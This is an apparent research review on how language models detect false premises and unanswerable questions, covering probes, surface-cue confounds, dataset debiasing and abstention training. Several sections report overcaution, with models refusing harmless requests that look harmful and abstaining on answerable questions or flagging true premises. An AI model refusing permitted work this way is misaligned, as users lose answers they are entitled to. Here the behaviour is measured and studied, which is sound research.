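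Probes for harmful requests showed a similar pattern. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but simple word-count classifiers did nearly as well. When the researchers made the harmful prompts harmless but kept their form, for instance by replacing "bomb" with "bread", the probes still flagged 63 to 92% of them as harmful.

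### Impossible maths and code

Du and Hu built probes from their 800 pairs of maths prompts and from 800 pairs of prompts about Python code. In each code pair, both prompts use the same kind of operation, but one expression returns a value and the other fails, for example because it adds a number to a word. Length distinguished the prompts no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.498 in both sets. Du and Hu did not test a bag-of-words classifier, so other differences in wording remain possible.

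For each model, they chose one layer and split the prompts into a training half and a test half. They then found the 100 directions along which the activations of the answerable training prompts varied most. They reasoned that answerable prompts differ in topic, format and sentence structure but not in whether they have an answer, so removing these directions from all the activations should make impossibility easier to detect. After removing the directions, they took the difference between the average activations of the impossible and answerable prompts, and scored each test prompt by the angle between its activations and this difference.

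The table gives mean AUCs for 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, each tested on both sets.

| Part of the activations that the probe uses | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.907 |
| Only the 100 directions | 0.890 |
| Everything except the 100 directions | 0.939 |

Removing the directions helped in 19 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. The final AUCs ranged from 0.841 to 0.993, so even small models contain the information.

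It is less clear whether the procedure removes wording. If the 100 directions carried only topic and form, a probe restricted to them should score little better than chance on well-matched pairs, but it scored 0.890. Either the pairs still differ in form, or these directions also carry relevant content, such as the size of a divisor.

The procedure also can't remove a cue that never varies among the answerable prompts. If every true-premise question opened with "When did", as in the Napoleon training set, the opening would not be among the removed directions, and the probe could still use it to separate the classes. Only matching the prompts themselves protects against this.

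Results for individual kinds of problem help show what the probe detects. In an earlier round with eight models, the AUC ranged from 0.970 to 1.000 for division by zero, which can be recognized from a single character, the zero. The AUC ranged from 0.552 to 0.958 for matrices that have no inverse, which the model has to recognize by comparing their entries. The best models' high scores on these matrices are therefore better evidence that they represent impossibility, though the matrices could still share a typical look, such as one row being double the other.

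### A harmful-request direction that sorts maths prompts

Du and Hu also computed a direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. This direction separated answerable from impossible maths prompts with a mean AUC of 0.834 across the 11 models (range 0.600 to 0.962), although the requests were not about impossible maths. A probe can therefore do well on a task even if its direction is not specific to that task.

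They attribute the 0.834 to surface variance that the two kinds of prompt share, such as topic, format and sentence structure. As evidence, they measured the cosine between the two directions (1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are perpendicular). It averaged 0.240 in the full activations, and about 81% of this overlap came from the 100 directions along which answerable prompts vary. When they removed those 100 directions from the two being compared, the cosine fell to 0.097, an angle of about 84 degrees.

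This supports their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the removed directions may carry more than surface features. Harmful requests and impossible problems also call for something other than an ordinary answer, so the overlap could partly reflect a general tendency to decline. Either way, a direction built from an unrelated contrast is a better baseline for a probe than an AUC of 0.5, which is too low.

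### From impossible maths to false premises

The most relevant test for false premises is a short one in an appendix. Du and Hu took directions computed from the maths prompts and applied them, without further training, to a cleaned set of 1,374 FalseQA questions, half of them with false premises. The AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across eight models from their earlier experiments, but they give no mean or figures for individual models. They treat the result as a boundary test of how far their findings about impossible problems might extend, not as main evidence about false premises.

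In the best model, a random false-premise question scored higher than a random true-premise one 90% of the time (an AUC of 0.90). The direction came from maths prompts, so it can't reflect the editing habits of FalseQA's annotators. Question length can't explain the result either, since length alone had an AUC of only 0.526 on these questions. The transfer is therefore stronger evidence that the signal tracks the false premise than an equally high score from a probe trained on FalseQA would be.

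However, the two datasets could share a cue. Many false-premise questions combine words that rarely appear together, as in "How long has the Sun been transparent?", and impossible maths prompts may be unusual too. A direction that tracked how unusual a prompt is would transfer between the datasets without representing any premise. The AUC also varies greatly between models, and the weakest model's 0.59 is not far above the AUC for length. In their main experiments, Du and Hu count a reversed ranking as a success, so an AUC of 0.41 becomes 0.59. If they did the same here, the weakest model may have ranked the questions the wrong way round.

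A stricter test would check how often the probe scores the false-premise question in each FalseQA pair higher than its partner. Crossed sets, such as the four questions about Austen and Shelley, would also prevent the probe from relying on individual names.

On natural questions from CREPE, Wagner's difference-of-means probes reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78 across five models, compared with 0.59 for a bag-of-words classifier and at most 0.67 for asking the model directly whether the premise was sound. On SelfAware, Wagner's trained probes scored 0.97 to 0.99, but the bag-of-words classifier reached 0.87. The lower CREPE scores are therefore better evidence of a signal beyond individual words.

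The gap of at least 0.15 between the probes and the bag-of-words classifier on CREPE doesn't prove that the probes detect premises. The classifier had to learn from a few hundred questions, while the probes used activations from models that had already learned a great deal about topics and styles. A small pretrained encoder, like the one behind the Approximate Question-side Effect, would be a stronger baseline. However, probes trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, which is some evidence against a cue specific to one dataset. Lavi and colleagues also report that directions from questions with passages generalise to CREPE.

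### True and false statements

If a model represents whether statements are true, a probe might use that signal to check premises. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, looked for such a signal with pairs like "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The sentences in each pair share a subject and template and differ in one content word.

Vicidomini measured the activations at the full stop that ends each sentence. Both sentences end in this same token, so any difference at that position must come from what the model computed about the earlier words. At the last word, the activations would also have differed because "star" and "planet" are different words. Without the full stop, the AUC averaged 0.534 before the model had done any processing, when it should have been exactly 0.5.

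Vicidomini found the single direction that accounted for most of the differences between paired sentences, rather than averaging those differences. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, this direction reached an AUC of 0.938 on 45 held-out pairs about well-known facts. Randomly swapping the "true" and "false" labels within pairs gave 0.588 on average, slightly above the chance level of 0.5 because the method selects the best layer. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts, the AUC was 0.792. The model could state only 32% of a sample of those facts. The lower AUC is some evidence that the direction reflects knowledge, because a signal that depended only on wording would not need to weaken when the model lacks knowledge. However, the two sets also cover different subjects, which could explain the drop.

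In a further test, a direction computed from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly all of the negated ones the wrong way round. A direction that tracked only whether "Sun" and "planet" belong together would treat the true statement "The Sun is not a planet" as false. A direction computed from both kinds of statement scored 0.954 on the negated ones. Minimal pairs alone had therefore controlled for the template but had not separated truth from association, which is also the difficulty with Obama and Kenya.

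These tests used only statements, so they don't show whether the same direction responds to a claim assumed in a question, such as "Why is the Sun a planet?"

### Pairs that differ in one slot

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested how much matching matters when researchers use a direction to change a model's behaviour. A language model helped them build "slot-flipped" pairs, which have the same template but differ in the part that should make a model abstain. There were three kinds:

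- **Invented names:** "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes a question about "Starlight Reverie", a novel that doesn't exist.
- **Ambiguity:** a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale* loses its year, so that it could refer to several films.
- **Harm:** a harmful action and its object become harmless ones.

For each kind of question, they computed a direction as the difference of means from 64 slot-flipped pairs. They also computed directions from unmatched datasets, for example by comparing questions about a fictional world with ordinary Google queries. They then steered Qwen3-4B by adding each direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model answered. For all three kinds of question, the slot-flipped directions changed the model's abstention rate more than the unmatched directions did. Random directions had no clear effect.

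The obvious explanation is that the unmatched directions also contained differences in topic and style, which do little to make a model abstain. The test questions were also slot-flipped pairs, which may have favoured directions computed from similar pairs. Itai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test on other kinds of data.

The invented-name pairs are closest to false premises, because a question about who wrote a novel presupposes that the novel exists. The pairs control for the template but not for familiarity, since the name that calls for abstention is always one the model hasn't seen. Adding the directions also made the model abstain more often on questions it should have answered. A general reluctance to answer or a reaction to unfamiliar names could explain this.

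The three directions also overlapped. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine between the invented-name and harm directions was 0.19. The model had been unsure who played a film character who doesn't exist, but it named an actress when the researchers subtracted the harm direction. So part of the harm direction seems to affect abstention in general, which makes it more plausible that Du and Hu's 0.834 reflects more than shared wording.

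### Does the model use the signal?

A model can detect an impossible problem without objecting to it. Du and Hu's probe separated the two kinds of maths prompt in Mistral-7B with an AUC of about 0.91, but the model noted a problem in only 29 of 50 impossible prompts.

To test whether the direction could affect replies, they steered four models with it and compared the results with random directions of the same size. Adding the direction raised the share of sound prompts that Mistral-7B treated as invalid by 33 percentage points for maths and 35 for code. Subtracting it lowered the share of impossible prompts that the model objected to by 38 and 44 points. Across the four models, with maths and code counted separately and adding and subtracting counted separately, 10 of the 16 effects were at least 30 points. These figures use the best of four steering strengths, and the strongest steering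 often produced gibberish.

The subtraction results suggest that the models' correct objections in maths and code depended partly on this direction. But Du and Hu did not steer any model on FalseQA, so they provide no such evidence for false premises.

A signal that detects false premises accurately may not affect the model's replies. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction separated invented entities from real ones with an AUC of 1.000, but steering with it barely changed the model's behavior and made it fabricate more. Steering with a refusal direction did change the replies, although that direction was only a weak detector. The perfect score may partly reflect how the invented names were spelled. The failed steering shows that this direction does not control the replies, but the model could still use information about the entity in some other form.

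Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to separate what a model represents from what it writes. They used 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions with missing or contradictory information. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and another predicted whether the model's written solution treated it as solvable. Across seven models, AUCs were 0.655 to 0.872 for the probe of actual solvability and 0.831 to 0.937 for the probe of the written solution. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.255 to 0.647, so they were only partly aligned.

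Warning in the prompt that a problem might be unsolvable often changed only the prediction about the written solution (in 19 to 55% of cases), and less often changed only the prediction about solvability (7 to 18%). Xiros and colleagues conclude that such warnings mainly affect the model's output, not its knowledge. They also found that made-up solutions differed from abstentions mostly on the probe for written solutions. Some of this follows from how the probes were trained, because every unsolvable problem had the same label for the solvability probe, whatever the model wrote, while the other probe's labels depended on the reply.

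Creating unsolvable problems by removing a condition from solvable ones controls for much of the topic, but it also changes the wording. A wording-only baseline would show how well those changes alone predict whether a problem is solvable. The probes also used activations recorded while the model wrote its solution. By then, the text might already have included a remark that something was missing, so these results don't show that the model had recognised the problem was unsolvable before it started to answer.

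Wagner tested whether a program could use information that Llama-3.1-8B's replies did not reflect. When a probe predicted that a CREPE question had a false premise, the program prompted the model to point out any false assumption. Otherwise, it gave the model only the question. The table compares this policy with three others on 120 questions with a false premise and 120 without.

| When the program asks for a premise check | False premises challenged | True premises challenged | Difference (points) |
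|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 17 |
| For a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% | 6 |
| For the 35% that the probe selects | 42% | 14% | 28 |

With the probe, the model objected more selectively but missed more false premises. The number of right challenges per wrong one rose from 1.3 to 3. Wagner describes this as roughly tripling precision, but precision in the usual sense, the share of challenges that were right, rose from 56% to 75% on this balanced test. If 13% of questions had false premises, it would rise from 16% to 31%. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar. When it checked every question, it challenged 76% of false premises and 78% of true ones. With the probe, it challenged 41% and 16%.

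The activations therefore contained information that would have improved the models' objections, but the models did not fully use it. This information may have concerned the topic rather than the premise, because a probe that relied on topic could also have helped if some topics in CREPE had more false premises than others. To test whether a direction represents false premises and whether the model uses it, researchers could compute the direction from crossed sets of questions and subtract it from the activations while the model answers new ones. If both are true, the model should correct fewer false premises and answer true-premise questions as before.

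## Which changes to the training data reduce reliance on surface cues?

Surface cues can enter training data through the questions or through the replies a model learns to give. Researchers can delete questions that carry a cue, rewrite them, generate more varied ones or change the replies. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from related tasks, so it is uncertain how well they would work for detecting false premises.

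### Pruning TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In its current version, each of 790 questions has one true and one false answer to choose from. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested whether a classifier could pick out the true answers without seeing the questions. It used six features of each answer:

- whether it starts with a negation, such as "no" or "there is no";
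- how many negations it contains;
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably";
- its number of words;
- the average length of its words;
- the share of its words that are different from one another.

The researchers divided the data into five parts, or folds, and tested a logistic regression classifier on each fold after training it on the other four. They kept both answers to a question in the same fold, so they never tested the classifier on one answer after training it on the other.

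The classifier reached an AUC of 0.715, mostly because of negation. Without the two negation features, its AUC fell to 0.592. The word "nothing" appeared in 61 true answers and no false ones. This pattern is partly legitimate, because "nothing happens" is often the right answer to a question about a superstition, but it also lets a model score well without knowing the facts.

Their cleaning method, Audit-Prune, removes the pairs that contribute most to such patterns:

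1. Fit the classifier to the remaining pairs, and find the average difference between true and false answers on each feature.
2. Score each pair by how strongly it reinforces those differences.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier and measure the AUC again.
4. Repeat until the AUC is no higher than a chosen threshold, here 0.53.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that do not push the AUC above the threshold.

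The score of pair i is

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| × |Δᵢ_f|,

where β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f and Δᵢ_f is the difference between the pair's two answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only the features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset's average.

Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored, and the AUC fell to 0.528. Refitting after each removal was essential, because the AUC never fell below 0.583 when the researchers scored the pairs only once, at the start. Pruning also changed the mix of topics, keeping only one of the ten pairs about politics but 78 of the 100 about general misconceptions.

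Namjoo and colleagues then trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA answers, using text representations from pretrained models. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and length typical of true ones. Eight of the nine did better after training on the pruned set than on the full one, and the difference was statistically clear for five. With representations from Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. Training on random subsets of the same size gave an average accuracy of 24.2%, so the smaller training set does not explain the gain. On 131 naturally worded pairs, no classifier did clearly better or worse.

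This is good evidence that pruning can weaken a shortcut. But 45.0% is still below chance, so the Llama-based classifier probably still used the cues to some extent. The AUC of 0.528 is also weak evidence about cues outside the six features, because the method was directly reducing that AUC.

### Adapting the method to questions

Audit-Prune examines answers, but the same procedure could work on questions. Most generators start from a true fact and corrupt it, which naturally produces pairs of true- and false-premise questions. Suitable features would be the opening word, the length, the number of negations, and the frequency of the rarest name, measured by Wikipedia page views. None of these shows whether a premise is true. How often two names occur together would be a poor choice, because it partly reflects real facts.

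Suppose that half of the questions in a dataset open with "Why", and that false-premise questions tend to open this way and to contain rarer names. The classifier's weights, ignoring signs, are 1.2 for the opening and 0.9 for name frequency. Questions that open with "Why" differ from those that don't by 2 standard deviations on the first feature, and Jane Austen differs from the novelist Susan Ferrier by 1.5 on the second. All the questions below have six words and no negation, so only the opening and the names matter.

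| False premise | True premise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Why did Susan Ferrier publish *Belinda*? | When did Jane Austen publish *Emma*? | 1.2 × 2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 3.75 |
| When did Susan Ferrier publish *Belinda*? | When did Jane Austen publish *Emma*? | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 |
| When did Jane Austen publish *Frankenstein*? | When did Susan Ferrier publish *Marriage*? | 0 |

The first pair would be removed first because it reinforces both cues. The third pair scores zero because its false-premise question has the more famous name, which goes against the pattern.

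Pruning becomes wasteful when a cue is strong. Suppose that in 900 of 1,000 pairs the false-premise question opens with "Why" and the true-premise one with "When", and that in the other 100 the openings are reversed. The opening alone then gives an AUC of 0.9. Reducing that to 0.53 requires deleting 788 of the 900 pairs, which leaves 212 in total. If every pair followed the pattern, no subset would be free of it. For generated data, it usually takes less work to fix the generator and produce new questions.

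### Adversarial filtering

Unlike pruning, adversarial filtering doesn't require anyone to list the cues in advance. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) analyses and tests the best-known version, AFLite. AFLite first trains a language model on a small part of the data and uses it to turn every other example into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then repeatedly splits these examples at random, training simple classifiers on one part and using them to predict the labels of the other. It removes the examples whose labels are predicted correctly most often, then starts another round of splits.

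The filtering method AFLite cut the sentence-pair dataset SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. Researchers then tested models on three groups of sentence pairs where overlapping words suggest the wrong answer. A model trained on all of SNLI scored 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% on these groups, while one trained on the filtered data scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%. A model trained on a random subset of the same size as the filtered data scored 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8%. Results on other tests were mixed, with small losses on some.

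The pretrained embeddings that AFLite uses may make "How many eyes does the sun have?" easy to classify because they encode facts about the sun. AFLite can't distinguish this from a question that is easy because its opening words predict the label, so it could remove the questions that best teach premise checking. Mislabeled questions would tend to survive, since classifiers seldom predict their incorrect labels.

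Namjoo and colleagues compared AFLite and Audit-Prune directly. After AFLite reduced TruthfulQA to 476 pairs, the six features Namjoo and colleagues measured still gave an AUC of 0.603. The comparison favours Audit-Prune because it targets those six features, and AFLite may have removed other cues that the features do not capture.

Filtering test data raises another difficulty because the result depends on which model did the filtering. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) adapts AFLite to test sets and warns that the filtered sets may be unfair.

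### Counterfactual rewriting

Counterfactual rewriting changes an example just enough to change its label, as FalseQA's annotators did. As in any matched pair, a model can still predict the label from the changed words alone.

Training on such data has had disappointing results. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited examples helped no more than a similar number of ordinary new ones, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult test examples.

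*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers an explanation for why training on examples edited to change their labels may not help. If people always make the same kind of edit, such as inserting "not", a model learns to look for that edit and neglects other relevant features. In theory, it can then do worse than a model trained without the edited examples. Similarly, if a generator of false premises always replaces a person's name, a model trained on its output might check names but overlook false dates, places and properties, so the edits should cover all of these.

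Adding only a few counterexamples can also lead models to replace one weak cue with another. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) reports that this happened when counterexamples made up about 1% of the training data or less.

Rewriting an example can also remove a cue while keeping the label. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that finds suspicious patterns in sentence pairs and rewrites the pairs to remove them. One pattern is an extreme word in each sentence, such as "always" in the first and "never" in the second, which usually signals a contradiction. In one example from the paper, the program removed this pattern and three others, and the sentences still contradicted each other. For false-premise questions, the equivalent would be to change a "Why did" opening to "When did" and keep the false event.

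*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) deletes a sentence containing a number from a maths problem, then asks a language model whether the problem can still be solved. If not, the shortened problem becomes an example of missing information. A model trained on these examples could learn that shortened problems are unsolvable, but the same procedure also finds sentences that a problem doesn't need. Deleting those would provide equally short problems that are still solvable.

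### More varied templates

Shaib and colleagues, whose models learned to associate one template with each kind of fact, recommend varying sentence structure within each subject area. For false-premise questions, each template also needs to produce true and false premises equally often. A model then can't predict the label from the template, even if there are only two templates. Without this balance, it could do so even with a hundred templates, if fifty produced only false premises and the other fifty only true ones. Once each template is balanced, adding more is useful because the model then has to handle new wording.

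It isn't known how much imbalance a premise detector can tolerate. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) varies the imbalance in training sets for models that judge maths solutions accompanied by somebody's opinion. In one set, 95% of wrong solutions and 5% of right ones came with the opinion that the solution was wrong. Other sets used shares from 50% to 100%, and in the balanced sets each opinion was equally common with right and wrong solutions. The same method could test premise detectors, by varying how often "Why did" appears with false premises in the training data.

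The four methods deal with different cues, so they work best in combination.

| Method | Cues it removes | Cues it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Those on the feature list | Cues that nobody listed, and combinations of features |
| Adversarial filtering | Those that a simple classifier can find in the embeddings | Cues that only a more complex classifier could find |
| Counterfactual rewriting | Those that both versions share, such as template and topic | The words that the edit changes |
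| More varied, balanced templates | Fixed phrases and openings | Names and topics |

### Stock corrections

Even when the questions are balanced, the replies in the training data can encourage a shortcut. If every correction starts with "That question contains a mistake", a model can learn when to produce the phrase without learning how to find the mistake. Hu and colleagues' model may have learned its objection that plants are not animals this way.

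In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied reliance on surface cues in refusals of harmful requests. They trained four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the replies to the harmful ones. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with two sets of requests, one harmful and one that only looks harmful.

| Replies to harmful requests in training | Complies with harmful requests | Complies with harmless requests |
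|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal only | 2% | 48% |
| Reason only | 6% | 71% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 2% | 66% |
| Reason only, naming the specific request | 5% | 80% |

Leaving out the stock refusal raised compliance with harmless requests by 32 percentage points and with harmful ones by only 4. If the model had simply become more willing to comply, the two increases would probably have been more similar, although the harmful requests were blatant and so easy to refuse. Moving the stock refusal from the start of the reply to the end also raised compliance with harmless requests, from 39% to 60%.

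Nobody has shown that the same holds for false premises, but the experiment would be easy to repeat. In one version of the training data, each correction would begin with a fixed phrase, as Hu and colleagues did with "tricky question". In another, each would begin with the relevant fact, such as "The sun is a star and has no eyes."

### Rewarding the right explanation

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) taught Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to explain why it can't answer a question. They first trained it on 4,600 written examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its replies. About 30% of the questions in the second stage were unanswerable. Their unanswerable questions include ones that have false premises, lack necessary information or pose unsolved problems.

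| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without the right explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation | 1 |

Another model graded the explanations against a reference. The model that wrote them also earned a point for using the right format, which does not affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

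These rewards favour abstaining only when the model is fairly sure that a question is unanswerable. Let u be the probability that it is, a the model's chance of answering correctly if it is answerable, and k its chance of giving the right explanation if it isn't. Abstaining earns more on average when

u(0.3 + 0.7k) > (1 − u)(1 + a).

If a is 0.6, a model that can never explain the problem should abstain only when u is above 84%. If it can explain the problem 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 65%. Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the threshold would fall to 41%, and the model would abstain far too readily.

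The table gives results on the researchers' own test. The last column is the difference between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions.

| Version | Answerable: right answer | Answerable: refuses | Unanswerable: refuses | Unanswerable: refuses and explains correctly | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% | −9.4 |
| Written examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% | 34.6 |
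| Rewards only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% | 52.6 |
| Both, no reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% | 47.3 |
| Both, no penalty for wrong refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.2 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% | 47.7 |

The finished model refused far more unanswerable questions than the original and hardly more answerable ones, so it had become more selective. The reward for explanations contributed little to this, as the gap between the two refusal rates was 47.3 points without it and 47.7 with it. It mainly raised the share of correct explanations, from 50.2% to 55.1%. The written examples mattered more for explanations, since the version trained only with rewards seldom gave a correct one. Learning to abstain also lowered accuracy on answerable questions, which was 67.5% when Liang and colleagues left unanswerable questions out of the training.

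Most of the test came from the same datasets as the written examples, so familiar cues may have helped. On Abstain-QA, which the model hadn't seen in training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and refusals of answerable ones from 15.3% to 16.8%. This gain is much smaller, but refusals again rose mostly on unanswerable questions. The researchers don't report separate results for false premises.

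### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting influential examples

Another approach is to find the training examples that most affect how often a model abstains, and change only those. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how giving each of 64,000 examples slightly more weight would change a model's tendency to abstain on 300 questions, most of which had unknown answers or false premises. The researchers selected the 1,600 examples predicted to encourage abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most. They then retrained four models after deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight, or replacing its replies with abstentions.

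Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the replies consistently increased abstention, and did so more than rewriting the same number of random examples. The table shows the results of rewriting the examples that should have discouraged abstention.

| Model | Recall, before → after | Precision, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
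|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% → 49.0% | 66.3% → 61.7% | 63.6% → 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% → 63.2% | 74.6% → 63.8% | 69.1% → 68.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% → 49.3% | 72.5% → 71.7% | 66.8% → 68.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% → 63.3% | 77.0% → 67.7% | 70.1% → 70.0% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models did not simply refuse more questions of every kind, because recall rose most on questions with unknown answers and false premises. But accuracy barely changed. In three of the four models, additional wrong abstentions roughly cancelled out the additional correct ones. The results for false premises include only recall, so they can't show whether the models also challenged more true premises.

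The rewritten replies may be part of the reason. The researchers drew them from 80 templates deliberately made general enough to fit any question, such as a statement of regret that the model could not verify the question's premises. The variety avoids dependence on a single phrase, but none of the replies identifies what is wrong with a particular question. A natural next test would be to use replies that name the false premise.

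### Checking assumptions against evidence

A system can also look up each assumption in a question instead of relying on what a detector learned from examples. In *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, Wang and Blanco (2025) had GPT-4o list the assumptions in each question, an average of 4.7 per question. For example, "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?" assumes that the fault can erupt. A model then checked each assumption against sentences retrieved from Wikipedia, and the system flagged the question if the model judged any of them false.

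With GPT-4o as the judge, this raised accuracy on FalseQA from 73.8% to 86.0%, about as high as Hu and colleagues' best trained model. Macro-F1 on CREPE rose from 62.6 to 69.9. Accuracy on (QA)² rose only from 72.3% to 73.9%, and retrieved evidence worked better there without the list of assumptions. The system needed no training on these datasets, which is an advantage because trained detectors may not transfer to new ones. A RoBERTa model trained on other datasets reached at most 56.1% on (QA)², where guessing gives 50%.

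The system's main weakness is false alarms. On FalseQA, 87.5% of its errors were objections to true premises. Since its accuracy was about 86%, it flagged roughly a quarter of the true-premise questions and missed only about 4% of the false-premise ones. Hu and colleagues' trained model had a similar accuracy but wrongly flagged only 12.8% of the true-premise questions.

Checking several assumptions per question probably adds to the false alarms, since models often reject true premises, as Wang and colleagues found.

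Poor retrieval accounted for about 24% of the errors that Wang and Blanco examined. For "How to open the door in the house?", the system retrieved a passage about open houses held by landlords. The system can also fail to list an assumption, which then goes unchecked. "Why can bald people grow beards?" rests on a true fact, but the person asking may also believe that facial hair and head hair are the same. Checking every assumption also takes several more model calls per question.

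### A test protocol

Testing on a random split of the questions can't show whether any of these changes worked. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, recommends also testing on a different dataset and controlling for length. A premise detector also needs to be tested on templates, names and topics that don't appear in its training data.

**Researchers can hold out one thing at a time.** If a generator can combine any template, name and topic, they can set aside a fifth of each and train only on questions that use none of the reserved items. This leaves 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the combinations for training, and about 13% are available for each of the first three tests below.

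| Test set | Templates | Names | Topics | A large drop suggests reliance on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New templates | Reserved | Familiar | Familiar | Sentence frames or openings |
| New names | Familiar | Reserved | Familiar | Particular names, or their rarity |
| New topics | Familiar | Familiar | Reserved | Subject matter |
| Everything new | Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | Any of these |

A single test in which everything is new would reveal a problem but not its source. The reserved names should be about as famous as the familiar ones, because otherwise a drop in performance could come from missing knowledge. Asking the model about each fact directly is another way to check for missing knowledge.

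Each template also needs its own score, because an average can hide one template on which a detector always objects. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) trains models on many templates, tests them on new tasks, and reports the best, worst and average scores across templates. A low score can also result from a flawed template, so *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) discards templates that nobody could answer properly. One of these was "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", with "other location" as the correct answer.

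Every test set should consist of matched pairs, with each changed name appearing equally often in true and false premises. Evaluators should report pair accuracy alongside recall and the false alarm rate, because the last two show whether misses or false alarms are more common. If the detector writes full replies, they should also record how often it identifies the right premise.

Evaluations should measure false alarms on ordinary questions from real users, drawn from a source not used in training, because adding ordinary questions to the training data may only teach a model to recognise their source. People need to check the premises of the test questions first, since some real questions contain false ones.

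The sample must also be large enough to confirm a low false alarm rate, such as the 1.6% at which about nine in ten objections would be right in ordinary use. A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 true-premise questions could still have a rate of 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.6%, we would need about 190 such questions with no false alarms, and more if there were any.
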